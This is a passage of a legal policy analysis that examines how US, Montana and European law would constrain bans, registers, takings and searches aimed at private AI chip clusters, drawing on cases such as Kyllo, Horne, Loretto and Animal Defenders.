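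Two federal appeal courts disagreed in April 2026 about whether Congress had the power to ban home distilling. The Fifth Circuit held that the ban exceeded both Congress's power to tax and its power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for collecting taxes. The Sixth Circuit upheld the ban 11 days later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress’ Power In Focus With Distilling Circuit Split* (2026). Both courts asked whether the ban was a necessary and proper means of collecting the tax, according to The Tax Adviser's *Circuit courts split on home-distilling ban*. The US Department of Justice (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to resolve the conflict.

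Somin (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Federal Law Banning Home Alcohol Distilleries*, notes that the Fifth Circuit did not consider the commerce power, which limits the ruling's importance. A chip ban based on the commerce power would probably survive whichever court is right. A chip register based on a tax would be more vulnerable to challenge, because a court would have to decide whether the risk of concealment justified a ban on keeping chips at home.

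### Compensation for chips that owners must give up

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. It doesn't stop the government from taking the property, so it would affect the cost of a chip ban more than its legality.

If a law made owners hand their chips to the state, the state would probably have to compensate them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that requiring raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government was a taking, and that the duty to compensate covers movable goods as well as land. If a state took 10,000 private clusters of 16 H100s, at the 2025 price of $500,000 per cluster, it would owe up to $5 billion. It might owe less for used chips, since compensation is normally based on market value.

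A government may be able to ban possession without compensating owners. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), a federal appeals court found that a state ban on devices that make a rifle fire faster was not a taking, even though owners received no compensation, because the law did not make them give the devices to the state or to anyone else. By the same reasoning, a state could order owners to sell, export or dismantle their chips without compensating them. It would also have a good chance of defending an order to switch the chips off, although a court might consider how much value the owner had lost.

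MIRI's draft is harder to classify because owners who had to move their chips to a monitored facility could still keep title to them. The government could describe the requirement as a rule about where chips may operate. Owners could respond that someone else now physically possessed their chips, and that the power to exclude others is central to ownership. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

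A smaller problem is that a sensor the state owned and fixed permanently inside a private server room might be a taking of property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York took a landlord's property when it made her accept a cable company's wires and boxes on her building, even though they occupied very little space. The Court indicated that a law requiring landlords to install equipment that they owned would be different, so a state might avoid the problem by making the chip owner buy the sensor.

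### Whether training is speech

US courts have given computer code partial protection as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to publish encryption programs online without an export licence. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protected his source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code could be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. The court applied a less demanding test because the order regulated what the program did when it ran.

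If these cases apply to AI, someone who publishes a training script has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection than someone who runs it. Running the script uses electricity and changes the numbers in a model, which looks like the function regulated in *Corley*. The owner of the chips could reply that the model will produce text, and that limiting chips restricts speech as limiting paper would. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

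But that tax applied only to the press, whereas a chip limit would apply equally to weather forecasting, video and language models. A court would therefore probably use the intermediate test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which concerned a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, the government must have an important aim unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not restrict more speech than that aim requires. A rule for particular kinds of training data would be more vulnerable because it would depend on content. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft would be the most vulnerable if they stopped scientists from publishing a method.

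In *Raich*, the US Supreme Court noted that Congress doesn't have to make detailed findings before it legislates, "absent a special concern such as the protection of free speech". Restricting training might raise that concern, so Congress would be wise to collect evidence of the danger before restricting it.

Federal courts require only that a law be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, unless it involves speech or another specially protected right. The cannabis businesses also argued that the federal ban violated their right to due process, but the First Circuit rejected that claim, according to Holland & Hart's *BUZZ Cannabis Newsletter June Special Edition 2025* (2025). The US Constitution contains no express right to own a computer, though some state legislators want to create such a right.

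### Montana's right to compute

Montana enacted the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes, and so infringe their rights to property and free expression. Any such action must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines a compelling interest as one of the highest order that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means".

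The Act would protect the visual-effects firm's server, because "computational resources" include hardware, software, algorithms and networks. "Government actions" include permits, tests and conditions as well as outright bans. A licence for clusters of 16 H100s would have to pass the Act's test, but a duty to register might not have to if it left the owner free to use the chips as before.

Because the Act protects computing "for lawful purposes," Montana could make it a crime to train certain models and then argue that the Act no longer protected that training. On that reading, a legislature could avoid the Act's test just by passing the prohibition. A ban on possessing the hardware would be harder to defend this way, because it would also prevent lawful uses such as rendering video.

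The Act lists some compelling interests, such as preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The list doesn't mention catastrophic harm from AI, but it isn't exhaustive, and the preamble says that some uses of powerful computers may put public health and safety at high risk. The Act also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) describes a compulsory shutdown mechanism too, but the enacted text doesn't require one.

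Montana's Act binds only state and local government, so a federal ban on private clusters would still apply in Montana. A later Montana legislature could also repeal the Act, though it could not change the state constitution as easily. The Act's findings trace the right to compute to the constitutional rights to property and free expression, but the Montana courts would decide whether that is correct.

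#### Other states

Several other legislatures have considered similar bills, most of them based on the *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). The New Hampshire House passed one in March 2026 after a committee approved it 15–0. The Senate sent it for further study on 14 May, according to the docket in New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) confirms that it did not become law. The New Hampshire House had already rejected a constitutional amendment with the same aim.

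An Ohio committee approved an amended right-to-compute bill on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* shows that the full House had not passed it by August. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the two-year session ends on 31 December. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) did not list South Carolina's and Virginia's bills among those moving in late April. LSSC, which defends local government powers, objects that most of these bills would set a very high legal standard for any local restriction on AI.

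*Right to compute explained*, by Barkley and Chinault, defends the laws with an example close to the visual-effects firm's position. If officials told a family that its home server was too powerful to run without special approval, they would be regulating access to computing power instead of harmful conduct. Barkley and Chinault want legislatures to target the conduct. That works for fraud, because victims complain, but it is much less useful when outsiders cannot tell that the forbidden conduct has taken place.

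### Narrow tailoring and conduct that is hard to detect

Under a test like Montana's, showing that harmful training is hard to detect would not be enough to justify a ban. A state would also have to show that the ban solved the problem and that no milder measure would. Montana's wording comes from federal constitutional law, so the state's courts would probably look to First Amendment cases, three of which deal directly with detection.

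In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the government defended a ban on computer-generated child sexual abuse images partly because prosecutors could not always distinguish them from photographs of real children. The Supreme Court refused to let the government suppress lawful material to reach unlawful material that looked the same. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), Massachusetts kept almost everyone out of a 35-foot zone around abortion clinics because police found it hard to prove that someone was obstructing the entrance. The Court struck down the law, holding that a state had to show that milder measures would fail, not just that a ban was easier to enforce.

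In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), by contrast, the Court applied its strictest test and upheld Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. The state already had a law against intimidating voters, but the leading opinion said many violations would go undetected because police generally had to stay away from the polls. The ban covered a small area, and a long history of intimidation at elections had shown that some restricted zone was needed.

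A chip ban has no such history. A court would probably ask why the state could not instead require registration, install a sensor, inspect at random or set a higher limit. To defend the ban, the state would need evidence, perhaps from testing these measures with real owners, that each had failed or would fail.

A state would have a better argument that a ban was necessary if inspectors could find private clusters but not tell what they were computing. A ban adds little when inspectors can't find the clusters, so a state that stressed how well they can be hidden would weaken its own case.

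### Proportionality in Europe

European courts usually ask whether a restriction is proportionate, meaning suitable for a legitimate aim and no more restrictive than necessary. In practice, this test can leave more room for broad, simple rules than Montana's does, though the two sound equally strict.

In *Commission v Italy* (C-110/05, 2009), the European Commission challenged an Italian ban on motorcycles towing trailers. The EU's Court of Justice agreed that the ban restricted trade, because hardly anyone would buy a motorcycle trailer they could not use, but upheld it as a road safety measure. Italy had to justify the restriction but did not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would work as well. The Court accepted that a state may choose simple, general rules that are easy for drivers to understand and for authorities to supervise.

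The judgment depended on the EU not having fully harmonised the rules on towing, which left Italy free to choose its own level of safety, and on the ban being suitable for reducing accidents. An EU country that banned private clusters could use the same argument if no EU legislation had settled the question. It could more easily defend a numerical limit, which an inspector can check by counting chips, than a ban on "dangerous" training, which is neither simple nor easy to supervise. The country might still struggle to show that its rule was easy to enforce, because a rack in a back room is hidden from view, unlike a motorcycle trailer on the road.

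An EU country would also have to notify the European Commission of its draft restrictions, because Directive 2015/1535 covers technical rules, including bans on using a product. It would normally have to wait three months before adopting them. Since *CIA Security* (1996), national courts have had to refuse to apply such a rule against individuals if the government failed to notify the Commission of it.

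#### General rules under the human rights convention

In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio. The ban had stopped a small animal welfare group from showing an advertisement, although nobody thought the group itself was a threat to democracy.

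The Court held that a state may use a general rule even if it produces some hard individual cases, because judging each case separately may bring uncertainty, litigation, expense and arbitrary decisions. It looked at how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the need for the ban, and at what might happen if the state relaxed it. Britain had considered exempting smaller groups or capping their spending, but wealthy interests could have set up many small groups and used each one's allowance. A developer could get around limits on compute in much the same way, by dividing a training run among many small owners.

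The Court also stressed that the ban was limited, since the group could still advertise in newspapers and online. By inference, a chip limit would be easier to defend if owners could keep smaller clusters and rent larger ones under supervision. A ban on all private training would leave no such alternative. If a government rushed that ban through without serious debate, it would also lose much of the deference the Court showed to Parliament.

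Property rights would probably be a weaker obstacle. After Britain banned most handguns in 1997, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a dealer's complaint in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v United Kingdom* (2000). The government had paid for surrendered guns but not for the dealer's lost future business. If a government banned chips and paid owners for their hardware on similar terms, the ban would have a fair chance of surviving in court.

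### Searching a house

The Fourth Amendment protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches, and the protection is strongest at home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis under lamps. They pointed a thermal camera at his house from a car across the street and saw that part of the garage was unusually warm. They used the image, along with informants' tips and electricity bills, to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

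The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the scan was a search, even though the camera recorded only heat from the outer walls. The government normally needs a warrant if it uses a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that it could otherwise discover only by going inside.

A garage with 16 H100s gives off heat much as the lamps in Kyllo did, which suggests that an officer would need a warrant to scan it with a thermal imager. The officer would not need one to notice two air-conditioning units from the pavement or hear their fans. The rule may weaken over time, because shops now sell thermal cameras that plug into a phone, and a court may one day have to decide whether they are in general public use.

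The Seventh Circuit treated electricity data similarly in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). The Illinois city ran its own electricity company and installed meters that recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting these readings was a search, because they could reveal what people were doing indoors, but that the search was reasonable without a warrant. The city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone, and its policy was to keep the data from the police unless they had a warrant or court order.

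The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave officials outside the utility easier access. A programme to find hidden clusters might do both. Detecting the rhythm of training takes at least two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as Naperville collected, and the authority would want the results for enforcement. A court that followed *Naperville* would probably require a warrant for such data from a house.

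The government might not need a warrant to get customer records from a private electricity company. Courts have often held that customers lose their privacy interest in records they leave with a business, and in *United States v. McIntyre* (2011) the Eighth Circuit applied that rule to electricity records. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for a long record of a phone's location. The Court has not decided whether detailed meter data deserves the same protection.

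### Searching a rented warehouse

Businesses have Fourth Amendment rights too. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), a man refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the inspector had no warrant. A tenant would normally have the same protection as an owner.

But inspectors can get a warrant for a business more easily than police can in a criminal case. *Camara v. Municipal Court*, decided on the same day as *See*, allows warrants for routine inspections that follow reasonable standards for an area, even without evidence of a violation at a particular address. For example, a chip authority could propose to visit all buildings in a district that have both a large power connection and a record of server deliveries. The law would need to set up the inspection programme first, and a court might reject the programme if its real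 purpose was to gather evidence for prosecutions.

A warehouse has less legal protection than a house against observation from outside. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed environmental officials to photograph an industrial plant from the air without a warrant, and in *Kyllo* it distinguished that case because it didn't involve a home. The next table applies the cases to a 16-chip cluster. Every entry is an inference, since no court has ruled on any of these situations.

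| Method | Cluster in a house | Cluster in a rented warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera in the street | Warrant very likely needed | Uncertain, but a warrant is less likely to be needed |
| Detailed meter data used for enforcement | Warrant probably needed if the city runs the utility | Uncertain, with a weaker claim to privacy |
| Entry to count chips | Warrant needed unless the occupant agrees | Warrant normally needed, possibly a routine inspection warrant |
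| Dealer's sales records | Usually available without a search of the house | Usually available without a search of the warehouse |

Congress could try to avoid the need for warrants by treating chip owners as a closely regulated industry. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed unannounced inspections of an automobile junkyard because the state had a strong interest in finding stolen cars and the law limited when and how inspectors could come. The exception is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to extend it to hotels and noted that it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running an automobile junkyard. A data centre company that rents out thousands of chips might one day qualify. The visual-effects firm, which buys a server to do other work, seems much less likely to.

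A warrant to count chips would not necessarily let an inspector read what was on them. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before searching the phone of someone they had arrested, because of how much a phone contains. If a firm's server held clients' unreleased films, a careful judge might allow an inspector to record serial numbers but not to copy files.

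In Europe, too, the right to respect for the home can cover business premises, as the European Court of Human Rights held in *Niemietz v Germany* (1992). In *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), the court found a violation of this right because competition officials had inspected a bakery company without a judge's approval and the company could not get an effective review afterwards. A European chip authority would be safest if it either got a judge's approval before an inspection or ensured that the company could get an effective review afterwards.

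### When suspicion is enough for a warrant

American police need probable cause for a criminal search, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime (*Illinois v. Gates*, 1983). In the earlier meter-data example, fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms were correct, so an alarm alone could hardly justify a search. A sales invoice for three H100 servers at the flagged address, with no matching entry in the register, would be much stronger evidence.

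Such an invoice would be evidence of a crime only if the law required registration. A registration requirement would therefore make it easier to get a warrant, even if few dishonest owners complied.

A duty to register private compute could conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a man for failing to register a sawn-off shotgun when registering it would have amounted to confessing a crime. A law that banned private clusters and required existing owners to declare them would have the same defect. Congress amended the gun law to prevent prosecutors from using a registration as evidence of an earlier or simultaneous offence, and the Court upheld the amended law in *United States v. Freed* (1971). The simplest solution for chips would be to open the register before any ban took effect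 and promise not to prosecute owners for what they declared.
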